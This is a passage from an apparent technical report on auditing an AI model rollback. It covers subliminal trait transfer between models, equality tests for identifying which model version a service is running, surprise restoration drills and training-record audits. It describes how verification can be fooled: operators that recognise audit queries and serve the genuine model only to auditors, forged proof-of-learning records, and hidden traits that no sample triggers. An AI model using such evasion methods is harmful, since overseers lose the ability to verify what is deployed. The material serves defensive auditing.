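The student sometimes picks up the trait. It may answer "cat" and may also work cat puns into its replies. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it, which has about 4 billion. Cloud and colleagues did not see it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

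In a rollback, the teacher and student almost always share a base. Here the teacher would be the night-200 version and the student the night-139 version, both descended from the same original weights. The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training with low-rank adapters. If that is right, a retailer that trains a nightly adapter has more reason to worry than one that retrains all the weights.

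A filter for refund promises would leave nearly all of this text in place. Even if 2% of the 6.1 million conversations from those 61 nights contained an improper promise, the filter would remove 122,000 and keep almost 6 million. Nobody has shown that a habit like promising refunds would spread through ordinary customer conversations, which are half written by customers and far more varied than lists of numbers. But the retailer can guard against it with little effort by dropping all replies written by versions 140 to 200, keeping each customer's opening question, and training on new answers from the restored version after checking a sample of them.

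Other models may have learned from the same conversations. If the marketing department used those conversations to train a model that writes e-mails, rolling back the assistant does not change that model. The retailer can find such models only if it has recorded who copied the data and what they trained with it.

### People who adapted to the faulty version

Restoring a model does not reset the habits of customers and staff, which affect what the system has to handle after a rollback. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model choices. Many users objected, some because they had become attached to the way GPT-4o wrote. OpenAI still had the old model, so it was able to make it available again to paying subscribers within days.

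OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a newer model rather than rolling back to an older one, but the case suggests that removing a version people rely on can create enough pressure to restore it. The retailer might face similar pressure from customers who got refunds easily, so it should decide before the rollback that lower satisfaction ratings alone are not a reason to reverse it.

Changes in customers' habits can also make a successful rollback look like a failure. Suppose that around night 139, customers asked about refunds in 3,000 of the 100,000 daily conversations, and the assistant made an improper promise in 0.5% of those, or 15 a day. Word then spread that the assistant was generous, and now 8,000 customers a day ask about refunds. The restored version still makes improper promises in 0.5% of these conversations, which now comes to 40 a day. An auditor who compared daily totals might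 suspect the retailer had restored the wrong version. The number of improper promises per refund request is a fairer measure than the daily total.

Staff adapt too. If they stopped checking the assistant's refunds months ago because customers seemed happy, the retailer has to tell them to start checking again.

### A checklist for the retailer

| What remains | How to find it | What to do | What the retailer may be unable to undo |
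|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds, credits and cancelled orders | Tool logs for nights 140 to 200 | Reverse each one only if nobody has changed it since | Money spent, and purchases made because of a credit |
| Promises in messages | Run the refund test questions' scoring on stored conversations | Write to the customers and decide which promises to honour | Customers' expectations |
| Tasks in progress at the switch | Checkpoints saved before the rollback | Compare with the payment records before resuming | Payments already made twice |
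| Approvals and single-use tokens | The server's own list of used tokens | Cancel any that are still open | Actions already taken with a reused token |
| Disclosed personal data | Logs of the withdrawn version | Warn the people affected | What the recipients know |
| Notes in memory | Version identifier on each note | Correct, mark or remove them | Older wording, if the store kept no history |
| Conversations saved for training | Version identifier on each reply | Leave out replies by versions 140 to 200 | The conversations a sound assistant would have had |
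| Other models trained on those conversations | Records of who copied the data | Test them and retrain if necessary | Models trained by people outside the company |
| Copies of the weights | Download logs and contracts | Publish the faulty file's hash and ask for deletion | Copies that nobody reports |
| Habits of customers and staff | Refund requests per day, and how often staff check refunds | Explain the change and restart the checks | Some customers' trust |

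## Testing from outside which version is running

When the retailer announces that the night-139 version is back in service, an auditor who sees only the assistant's answers has to judge the claim from them. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Two versions usually differ in how often they give each answer, and the auditor can measure that difference.

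### How an equality test works

An equality test is a statistical test of whether two sets of outputs came from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the approach for language models. Applied to a rollback, it has four steps:

1. While the old version is live, ask it a fixed list of questions, each many times, and store the answers as a baseline.
2. After the claimed rollback, ask the same questions with the same settings.
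3. Calculate how much the two sets of answers differ.
4. Work out how often two sets of answers from one unchanged version would differ by at least that much. This probability is the p-value.

The auditor chooses a threshold in advance, commonly 5%, and concludes that the versions differ if the p-value falls below it. The threshold is also the false-alarm rate, so at 5% the auditor will wrongly accuse about one in twenty operators that restored the right version. The test's power is the chance of catching an operator that is running the wrong version.

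If a model's weights are public, anyone can download them and generate reference answers at any time. But the retailer's nightly versions are private, so an outsider who didn't question the night-139 version while it was live has nothing to compare the restored one with. Nobody knew on night 139 that this version would matter, so the auditor has to collect baselines routinely, which is cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5,000 short answers cost between $0.06 and $0.96 for the four models it priced. At those prices, a 5,000-answer baseline for each of 200 nights would cost between $12 and $192.

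An auditor who missed the chance could ask the retailer to load the old version on a spare machine and test it there. The auditor would then need other proof that the machine held the night-139 files, such as a match with a hash published at the time.

The auditor should also run the test on the faulty version before the retailer withdraws it. If the test can't distinguish the night-139 answers from the night-200 answers, the retailer would pass whichever version was running.

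### A worked example

The counts in this example are invented. The auditor asks the assistant, "Pick a gift-wrap colour for me: red, blue or green," 100 times before and 100 times after.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from night 139 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| After the claimed rollback | 34 | 36 | 30 |
| Expected in each row if the version is the same | 42 | 33 | 25 |

The expected counts are the averages of the two rows. A standard measure of the difference, the chi-squared statistic, takes each observed count, subtracts the expected one, squares the result, divides it by the expected count and adds everything up. Both rows differ from the expected counts by 8, 3 and 5, so

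χ² = 2 × (8²/42 + 3²/33 + 5²/25) ≈ 5.59.

With three possible answers, the p-value is e^(−χ²/2), or about 0.061. An unchanged version would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time, so an auditor using the 5% threshold can't reject the retailer's claim. If the auditor had collected 200 answers from each version and found the same percentages, χ² would have doubled to 11.19 and the p-value would have been 0.004.

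Miao and colleagues apply this calculation to five such questions and combine the five p-values. Their formula gives the most weight to the smallest p-values, because two models may answer four questions alike and differ only on the fifth.

### How many answers the auditor needs

The more alike two versions are, the more answers it takes to tell them apart. For a question with two answers that are about equally common, an auditor who wants 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate needs roughly

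n = 4/d²

answers from each version, where d is the difference in how often they give one of the answers.

| Share answering "red" in the two versions | Difference | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 100 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 400 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 5 points | 1,600 |
| 50.5% and 49.5% | 1 point | 40,000 |

The auditor can always collect more answers from the current version, but can't enlarge the baseline once the old version is gone. With a baseline of m answers and unlimited later ones, the smallest difference the auditor can detect with 80% power is about 1.4/√m, or 4.4 percentage points for a baseline of 1,000 answers. If the versions differ by less than that, the auditor has to collect a larger baseline at the start or find questions on which they differ more.

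### What the published tests have found

Gao and colleagues compare longer answers. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. They add the average count within the old set to the average within the new set, then subtract twice the average between the sets. If two old answers agree at 12 positions on average, two new answers also agree at 12, and an old and a new answer agree at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For two sets from the same model, it would be close to zero. This statistic is a form of maximum mean discrepancy. To get a p-value, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random sets and recalculate the statistic to see how large it gets by chance.

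They tried the method on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and ten answers to each. The alterations included quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save money, and watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written. The median power was 77.4%, though the test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected further training of a small Llama model more than half the time after only 42 training steps. This worked even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

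"Model Equality Testing" reports tests run in the summer of 2024 on 31 commercial services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test can't show whether a company had quantized the model, changed its settings or made a mistake. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, and the paper discloses this.

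Newer tests need much shorter answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers in four languages, such as a random number from 1 to 100. Models favor certain answers even when asked to choose at random, and these preferences help identify them. When asked for that number in English 30 times, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

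Bruckner reports an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that the threshold can be set so that the test rejects 7.3% of honest claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. With only about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6%. These rates are low enough to pick out services that deserve a closer look, but too high to justify accusing anyone. If the errors were independent, an honest operator tested monthly with the full set of requests would have a 60% chance of failing at least once a year.

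Miao and colleagues did better with five multiple-choice questions, each answered 50 times. They tested 16 current models, substituting each one for each of the other 15, for a total of 240 pairs. The average p-value was around 0.5 to 0.6 when the service ran the model it claimed to run, and between 0.001 and 0.0001 for most substitutions. In the hardest case, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, it was about 0.005. However, the 16 models are separate products, and some of the pairs come from different companies. The retailer's night-139 and night-200 versions started from the same original weights and may be much more alike.

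An auditor who has the old version's weights can use a more sensitive comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the service with a reference model, in this case the old version. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor collects one answer from the service and generates 100 with the reference model. The auditor scores each answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens its words appear, then ranks the service's answer among the 100. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest across the prompts, so bunched ranks indicate that the models differ.

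This test was usually more powerful than Gao and colleagues' for the same number of requests. It detected 4-bit copies of three small models reasonably well, but hardly ever detected 8-bit copies of two of them. The retailer's auditor could not use it with access to outputs alone, because it requires the night-139 weights.

### Honest changes that look like another model

An equality test detects any difference in the answers, including those unrelated to the weights. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B as served by Hugging Face, the older test flagged it every time because each answer was missing a space at the start. After they restored the space, the test flagged the service only 21% of the time. Changing the hardware mattered less. When they ran the same three models on two types of GPU, the two tests reported a difference in 6% to 14% of trials, compared with the 5% expected by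 chance.

Prompts and settings can greatly affect whether a model passes an audit. Miao and colleagues changed the settings of four models without changing the models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after small changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase.

This is a serious problem for the retailer, which combined the night-139 weights and system prompt with its current filter and refund documents. No baseline exists for that combination, so a genuine rollback could fail the test. Questions about gift-wrap colours are better than questions about refunds because the filter and the documents are unlikely to affect the answers. The auditor should also use new accounts, so that notes in the memory store don't change the answers.

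Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, offer a more general solution, which they developed for coding agents. It works as follows:

1. List every configuration in which the operator is allowed to run the model, including its system prompts, reasoning modes and number formats.
2. Collect a baseline in each configuration.
3. Compare the service with each one, using several kinds of evidence, such as how the agent works through a task and how it answers separate test questions.
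4. Reject the operator's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence.

The last condition prevents an operator from matching one configuration on some of the evidence and a different one on the rest.

Lu and colleagues wrongly rejected 68.6% of honest services running Qwen3.5-27B when they compared them only with the model's default configuration. Using the full list of configurations reduced the figure to 1.4%. Collecting more evidence doesn't solve the problem of a single baseline. Across six settings with open models, quadrupling the evidence from the agents' work raised the rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%, because a larger sample makes harmless differences easier to detect.

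In tests by Lu and colleagues, CertClaim kept false accusations within its limit in all 18 settings and detected nearly all substitutes. It failed mainly on mixtures, missing many of the models made by blending the weights of the coding model Devstral with up to 25% of its predecessor's. A model that continues to learn in small steps could differ from its previous version by just as little.

For the retailer, the list of configurations would have to include old weights with new filters. The retailer could run those combinations on a spare machine during a restoration drill and let the auditor query them. The list should be short, because each added configuration gives a dishonest operator another way to pass the test.

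### When only part of the traffic goes back

The retailer may have restored the old version on most of its servers but not all. If the faulty night-200 version still answers a tenth of the requests, a 20-point difference between the versions shrinks to 2 points in the combined answers. By the formula above, the auditor would then need 10,000 answers instead of 100. If one server in fifty still runs the faulty version, the auditor would need 250,000.

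Baselines from both versions make it easier to estimate what share of requests the faulty version still answers. Suppose 50% of the night-139 answers and 30% of the night-200 answers were "red", and 46% are "red" after the rollback. The faulty night-200 version is then probably answering about (50 − 46)/(50 − 30), or 20%, of the requests. Miao and colleagues make such estimates from all five questions at once. In their simulations, when half the traffic went to another model, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and by 3 points with 200.

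A question that the two versions always answer differently is better still. Even if the faulty version handled only 2% of requests, the chance of missing it in 150 tries would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for partial substitution. It looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. For each answer, the auditor runs the claimed model and adds up how surprising each token was compared with what the model would expect on average. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a score

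z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprise at token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are its expected value and variance. The auditor then adjusts the assumed temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores balance around zero. This removes much of the effect of honest differences in settings, which shift all the answers together. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. The service fails if there are more of them than the claimed model would normally produce in any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

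The test flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution 99% of the time in the median of 16 settings. But it was much weaker when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the case most like a rollback. The table shows how often the test caught a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but sent some requests to Qwen3.6-27B.

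| Answers and source of the older model | 5% of 200 requests | 10% of 200 | 25% of 200 | 10% of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Short, developer's own platform | 11% | 42% | 78% | 71% |
| Longer, outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Longer, developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The two bottom rows involve the same older model, so the large gap between them presumably comes from how the two companies run it. An auditor can't assume that a test that worked on one service will work as well on another. Adapted versions of the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues did worse. *API-TAIL* set those tests' thresholds to allow for the same range of honest settings, and neither test then caught a 10% substitution in the main short-answer trials. *API-TAIL* also requires the claimed model's weights.

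All these calculations assume that each request goes to a random server. But the retailer keeps each customer on one version throughout a conversation, and an operator may assign whole regions or groups of accounts to one version. An auditor with a single account could ask 10,000 questions and never reach the faulty version. With the same budget, the auditor would do better to ask fewer questions, spread over many accounts, places and times of day.

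### Operators that recognise the auditor

A dishonest operator can give the auditor the old version and everyone else the new one. This is easier after a claimed rollback than in most cases researchers have studied, because the operator may have the genuine old version ready to load and would then only need to recognise the auditor's requests.

Fixed test questions make an audit easy to recognise, because a customer-support assistant rarely gets 50 requests for a random number from the same account. Lu and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on ten leaked audits. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it recognised at least 99.6% of later audits that used invented coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of those that used real problems from the same software projects as other users' requests.

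Recognising test questions matters most when the versions are similar. Lu and colleagues let the genuine model answer half of one set of test questions while a substitute handled everything else. They still caught the substitutes that worked differently on ordinary coding tasks, but detection fell to 15% for a 4-bit copy and 10% for a copy edited to preserve the model's behaviour.

The retailer's auditor could therefore reword questions that real customers have asked, and send each one only once from any account. Bruckner also recommends rewording, but hasn't tested whether the answers stay comparable. Zhu and colleagues' test suits this approach because it needs only one answer to each prompt, though they haven't tried it against an operator that knows how it works. The auditor could also ask the retailer's customers to volunteer their conversations. The operator can't easily treat those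 conversations differently without also changing the service for ordinary customers.

### Behaviour that no sample triggers

Two versions can give the same answers to every question the auditor asks and still differ in a way that matters. If a version reveals a customer's address in one in 10,000 conversations, the auditor needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it does so only after a particular phrase, millions of ordinary questions may not trigger it.

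Training for one purpose often changes a model's answers to unrelated questions, as Gao and colleagues found with computer code. An auditor may therefore be able to detect a wrong version without triggering its fault. But one of the models Lu and colleagues tested was a copy of Qwen3.5-27B altered to stop it refusing requests, and Gao and colleagues' test, adjusted for all the permitted configurations, did worse than chance at distinguishing the copy from the original. An auditor concerned about a particular fault has to test for it directly, as well as checking the version.

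### How far a match supports the operator

If the current answers match the night-139 baseline and clearly differ from the night-200 baseline, they strongly support the retailer's claim that the night-139 version is now running. This evidence covers only the accounts and hours the auditor sampled, so it makes sense to repeat the test at unannounced times.

A match can't identify the exact file. The night-140 version already contains the contractor's bad examples, but it may answer ordinary questions almost exactly as the night-139 version does. The auditor can measure the test's precision by comparing baselines from neighbouring nights. If the test can distinguish only versions that are at least ten nights apart, a match with night 139 means the running version comes from somewhere around nights 130 to 148.

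Output tests also can't show in advance that a rollback is possible. On night 200, the assistant gives the same answers whether the night-139 files are intact, damaged or deleted.

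## Auditing with sealed records and surprise drills

To find out whether the night-139 files still work, the auditor has to get the retailer to use them. The auditor may have no access to the retailer's machines, but can demand evidence and choose when the retailer must produce it. A retailer that chose which version to demonstrate could pick an easy one, so the demonstration is stronger evidence if the retailer has to commit to its records before learning which of them the auditor wants to see.

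### A protocol for surprise drills

The retailer carries out the first two steps before it puts a new version into service. The rest follow when the auditor calls a drill.

1. The retailer runs the new version on a fixed list of test questions and stores the answers.
2. It puts the answers and the hashes of all the version's parts in one file, adds a random string and the previous version's published hash, and publishes the hash of the result.
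3. On a day the retailer doesn't know in advance, the auditor draws several versions at random.
4. The retailer restores each of them within a deadline, such as four hours.
5. The auditor checks the restored files and their answers against the published hashes.

Each version's hash is computed partly from the previous hash, so the retailer can't later remove or insert a version without changing every hash after it.

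Parts of this protocol come from published work. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) proposed unannounced checks with a response deadline for companies that store other people's files. It noted that firms already retrieve files in "fire drills" to test their disaster recovery. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) seals records before a random draw to audit the training of language models. This protocol adds sealed test answers and drills on whole versions of a deployed system, and nobody appears to have tried the combination in practice.

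The draw must be one that neither side can influence. The design by Xia and colleagues uses drand, a public service that regularly publishes a new random number. The auditor combines the next number with the latest sealed hash, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check which items the auditor should have drawn. The auditor could still wait for a favorable number, but sealing the audit dates in advance prevents this.

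The four-hour deadline prevents the retailer from quietly rebuilding a version it has lost, because even three nights of replay take 12 hours. Juels and Kaliski similarly count a block of data as missing if the storage company can't read it within the agreed time.

Matching answers don't prove that the retailer restored the model, because the retailer has its own copy of the sealed answers and could send them back without loading it. The comparison therefore catches honest failures, such as a missing index, but not fraud. To catch fraud, the auditor should also ask new questions during the drill, then pick one or two of the drawn versions, load their sealed files on a machine the auditor controls and repeat the questions there. If the retailer faked one of ten restorations and the auditor rechecked two, the chance of choosing the fake would be 20%.

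### How many versions to draw

Suppose that 10 of the retailer's 200 nightly versions can't be restored and the auditor draws 10. The chance that all 10 work is

190/200 × 189/199 × … × 181/191 ≈ 59.15%,

so the drill finds a bad version with a probability of 40.85%. Xia and colleagues calculate the same figure for bad steps in a training record, and their tables also give the number of draws needed for a higher chance.

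| Bad versions among 200 | Chance that 10 draws find one | Draws for a 90% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 180 | 198 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 74 | 120 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 41 | 73 |
| 20 | 66% | 21 | 40 |

A clean result on 41 random draws is good evidence that fewer than ten versions are bad, but 41 draws would find a single bad version only 20.5% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that any particular version is good. Juels and Kaliski point out that the best assurance for a specific file comes from retrieving it. The auditor should therefore add a few chosen versions to the random ones, such as the last version before each major change.

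Many failures affect a large group of versions at once, which makes them much easier to find. If the change in order codes on night 160 had broken all 159 earlier versions, one draw would have about an 80% chance of finding the problem, and three draws about 99%.

The size of the archive has little effect on how many draws the auditor needs. An operator that deployed new weights every hour would have 4,800 versions after 200 days. If 5% of them were bad, the auditor would need 45 draws for a 90% chance of finding one, compared with 41 for an archive of 200.

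If each restoration takes 40 minutes on one set of spare machines, 41 restorations take about 27 hours. The auditor could instead draw ten versions a month and reach 93% after five months, assuming the retailer neither repairs nor loses any versions during that time. Versions that have passed should stay in the draw, because otherwise the retailer would know which ones it could safely neglect.

A low chance of detection can still deter an operator if the penalty is large enough. Xia and colleagues consider an operator that keeps its gain only if nobody catches it. If the chance of detection is P, cheating loses money on average when the penalty is more than (1 − P)/P times the gain. The penalty must therefore exceed 1.45 times the gain if the chance is 40.85%, and 19 times if it is 5%. Deleting one 140 GB version saves so little that even 19 times the saving would be a modest fine. An operator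 that deleted a version to hide evidence of a serious fault would have much more to gain, so the fine would have to be much larger.

### Why a restored version may answer differently

Checking a restored version's answers is difficult because rounding can change them even when the model always takes the most likely word. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software may split its sums differently depending on the number of requests, so the same question can produce slightly different scores at different times. In the bfloat16 format, the next number above 12.5 is 12.5625. If "no" scores 12.5625 and "yes" scores 12.5, a single change in rounding can make them tie. The model may then choose a different word, which can change the rest of the answer.

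Short answers are more likely to repeat exactly. If each word had a 0.1% chance of changing, a 200-word answer would come out identical 82% of the time, and a one-word answer 99.9% of the time.

The retailer can also run the test questions one at a time, on the same type of GPU and with the same software, both when it seals the answers and when it restores the version. Or it can use software that splits each sum the same way for any batch size, though such software is usually slower.

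Recent research may eventually let an auditor repeat the calculation on different equipment. When Xia and colleagues multiplied the same 16-bit matrices on a GPU and an ordinary processor, between 0.042% and 0.195% of the results differed. They cite Verde, a 2025 system built on operations that give the same bits each time, and Hawkeye, which in 2026 reproduced the matrix multiplications of Nvidia GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor. With a method like Hawkeye's, an auditor might be able to check the retailer's matrix multiplications without its GPUs, but producing an answer also involves other calculations.

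If some variation remains, the auditor should compare the answers rather than their hashes, because a single changed comma would change the hash. The retailer can measure the normal variation by running the questions twice on the night it saves the version. If 97 of 100 answers repeated that night, a restored version that repeats 96 is probably the right one, and one that repeats 60 probably isn't. For answers that vary more, the auditor can use an equality test.

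### What a version's hash should cover

Comparing the wrong hashes can also mislead an auditor. The cloud company DigitalOcean lets customers return an AI agent to an earlier version, but according to its documentation, the redeployed agent gets a new hash, presumably because the hash identifies the deployment as well as its content. An auditor who expected the old hash to reappear would wrongly conclude that the rollback had failed.

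DigitalOcean's customers also can't return to a version if they have since deleted its knowledge bases, routes or guardrails. This suggests that a version points to some of its parts instead of containing them. A hash of such pointers could still match after the parts had changed. If the retailer's record for night 139 only named the index "refund-policies", the name would be the same on night 200 even if every document were different.

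The retailer should therefore keep a content record, which lists the hashes of a version's parts, apart from a deployment record, which states when and where it put that content into service. After a rollback, the old content hashes should reappear in a new deployment record. The content record needs some care:

| Part | What to record | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | A hash of the numbers in a fixed order and format | Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash |
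| Prompts and settings | The full text and every default value | A software update changes a default that nobody wrote down |
| Retrieval index | Hashes of the documents and the index built from them | The index keeps its name while its content changes |
| Rented base model | The supplier's version identifier and a set of sample answers | The retailer can't hash weights it doesn't hold |
| Serving software | The exact release, number format and type of GPU | The same weights give slightly different answers |
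| User memory | A hash of a separate copy, with the time of copying | The store changes before the auditor can check it |

Separate hashes also help when a rollback deliberately mixes versions. The auditor can confirm that the retailer restored the weights and prompt from night 139 and kept the current filter. With a single hash for the whole system, the auditor could tell only that something had changed.

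### Checking that files still exist

Drills take too long to run often on all 200 versions, but a quicker check can at least establish that the retailer still has the files. Having the published hash is not evidence of this, since the retailer can keep the hash after deleting the file.

Juels and Kaliski begin with a simple solution. Before handing over a file, its owner hashes it together with a secret key and keeps the hash. Later the owner reveals the key and asks the storage company for the same hash, which the company can calculate only if it has the file. But the owner needs a new key and stored hash for every check, and the company has to read the entire file each time. For the retailer's 28 TB of nightly weights, each read would take more than six hours at 1.25 GB a second.

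*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) proposed checking a random sample of blocks instead. The owner calculates a tag for each block before handing over the file. When the owner asks about certain blocks, the company combines them and their tags into one short proof. According to the later *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, the request and the proof are each slightly more than a kilobit, and the owner can repeat the check any number of times without downloading the file.

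If 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks are damaged, checking 460 random blocks finds the damage more than 99% of the time, because the chance of missing it is only about 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or 1%. The number of blocks needed depends on the share that is damaged and hardly at all on the length of the file. However, if a single block is damaged, the same check finds it only 4.6% of the time, and Ateniese and colleagues note that one wrong bit can be enough to destroy an encrypted file.

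A proof of retrievability deals with this by making small damage repairable. The method of Juels and Kaliski works as follows:

1. Add error-correcting data to the file. In their example, every 223 blocks become 255, and the owner can recover the originals even if 16 of the 255 are wrong.
2. Encrypt the result.
3. Add blocks of random-looking values, called sentinels, and shuffle everything. The storage company can't distinguish the sentinels from the encrypted data.
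4. At each check, reveal the positions of some sentinels and ask for their values.

A company that deletes a large part of the file will almost certainly delete some sentinels too. If it damages only a few blocks, the owner may not notice but can still recover the file.

Juels and Kaliski consider a 2 GB file with a million sentinels, which grows by about 15% in total. The owner asks for 1,000 sentinels per check, so the million sentinels allow one check a day for nearly three years. If the company damages 0.5% of the blocks, each check has at least a 71.3% chance of detecting it, and the chance that 12 checks all miss it is less than one in a million. The chance that this much damage makes the file unrecoverable is less than one in 200,000.

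Both methods assume that the owner prepares the file and somebody else stores it, but the retailer does both. If it inserted its own sentinels, it would know where they were and could keep them while deleting the model. The auditor would have to prepare each file instead, on the night the retailer saved it, which requires access to the weights.

A Merkle tree, which Juels and Kaliski mention as a less efficient alternative, avoids this. The retailer hashes every block of the file, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and publishes that last hash, called the root. Later the auditor names random blocks, and the retailer supplies each one with the neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the root. With blocks of 4,000 bytes, the 140 GB weights file has 35 million blocks, and each needs 26 hashes of 32 bytes. Checking 460 blocks therefore means sending about 2.2 MB, so the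 auditor sees only a tiny part of the weights each time. Checking all 200 versions takes less than 450 MB.

Even a perfect storage check can't replace a drill, because an intact file may no longer run. Juels and Kaliski also acknowledge that a storage company can pass every check and then refuse to hand over the file.

### Checking how a version was trained

A sealed hash can prove that the night-139 weights haven't changed since that night, but not how the retailer trained them. The auditor may need to know this if the retailer says it has rebuilt the assistant without the contractor's examples.

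Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a developer save the weights at regular intervals during training. The developer also records which examples it used at each step, their hashes and the settings. It encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The verifier then checks the record:

1. Confirm that the starting weights look like freshly drawn random numbers, or come with a valid training record of their own.
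2. In each pass through the data, find the intervals in which the weights changed most.
3. Load the weights saved at the start of each of these intervals, repeat the training and measure how far the result is from the weights saved at the end.
4. Reject the record if any distance exceeds a set threshold.

Jia and colleagues check the largest changes because honest training tends to move in small steps, so a forger's shortcuts are likely to appear as unusually large ones. They argue that forging a record by working backward from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training.

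For a system that trains every night, the first step creates a long chain, because each night's record depends on the one before. Jia and colleagues multiply the chances of success along such a chain. If each honest record had a 99.9% chance of passing, all 139 nights' records would pass only 87% of the time.

The bigger difficulty is that reruns on ordinary hardware differ slightly, so the verifier has to accept any rerun whose weights fall within some threshold distance of the recorded ones. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that this threshold must be above the normal error of a rerun but far below the distance between complete training runs with different random choices. A forger can exploit the accepted distance. Suppose the verifier accepts a distance of 0.01 per interval. A developer who shifts the weights by 0.01 in the same direction in each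 of 100 intervals moves them by 1.0 in total, yet every interval passes because each check starts from the weights already in the record.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that different sets of weights can also fall within the same threshold. A successful replay therefore shows that the recorded training could plausibly have produced the weights, but doesn't prove that it took place. The choice of intervals is another weakness, because a forger who knows that the verifier checks those with the largest changes can carry out that training honestly and fake the rest.

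### Sealed training records and random replay

ReplayAudit, the system built by Xia and colleagues, accepts no difference at all and includes random checks. They designed it for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model and can't see whether the company did the work. In the full design, an audit has five stages:

1. The customer and the company fix the base model, the data, the settings and the rules for the draw.
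2. At every training step, the company seals a record with hashes of the training state before and after the step, a hash of the examples used, the reported error and the size of the change to the weights. Every few steps it also stores a full training state.
3. After the last step, the company seals the whole sequence.
4. The auditor draws some of the steps.
5. For each one, the auditor loads the nearest earlier full training state, repeats the training up to that step and rejects the record if anything differs, even by one bit.

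The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual their reported error and weight change are, then draws about 80% of the sample from the top 15% and the rest from the remaining steps. Because the company could have invented the reported numbers, the auditor uses them only to choose which steps to replay, and passes or fails each step on the result of the replay.

Xia and colleagues tested the system by training an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps, saving the full training state every five. They planted a false error report at step 19, a false report of the weight change at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The random draw selected steps 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34, 35, 51 and 74. The first seven passed. At step 35 the recorded weight change was zero, but the replay produced about 0.085, so the auditor rejected the record and stopped. The audit had repeated 34 steps and taken about 145 seconds,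 compared with 363 seconds for the training. The draw had missed step 19, and the audit ended before reaching step 51. Separate checks of those two steps caught both faults.

They then used a smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, to measure whether favouring suspicious steps saves time. For each kind of fault, they calculated how many draws would give at least a 90% chance of selecting a faulty step. They timed audits of that size on an honest training run, so that no audit would stop early.

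| Fault among 100 steps | Faulty steps in the top 15% | Draws, ordinary and ranked | Median audit time, ordinary and ranked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 and 12 | 265 s and 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 and 6 | 189 s and 63 s | −67% |
| Updates skipped at 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 and 46 | 265 s and 365 s | +38% |

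The ranking helped when faulty steps looked unusual. The skipped updates looked ordinary, so the auditor used most of the draws on the wrong steps. The savings also depend on knowing where the faults are, which a real auditor would not, because Xia and colleagues used those positions to choose the number of draws. A dishonest company could remove the ranking's advantage by reporting smooth, ordinary-looking numbers. Drills carry the same risk. If the bad versions were all recent, an auditor who drew mostly versions from before the change in order codes would do worse than one who drew at random.

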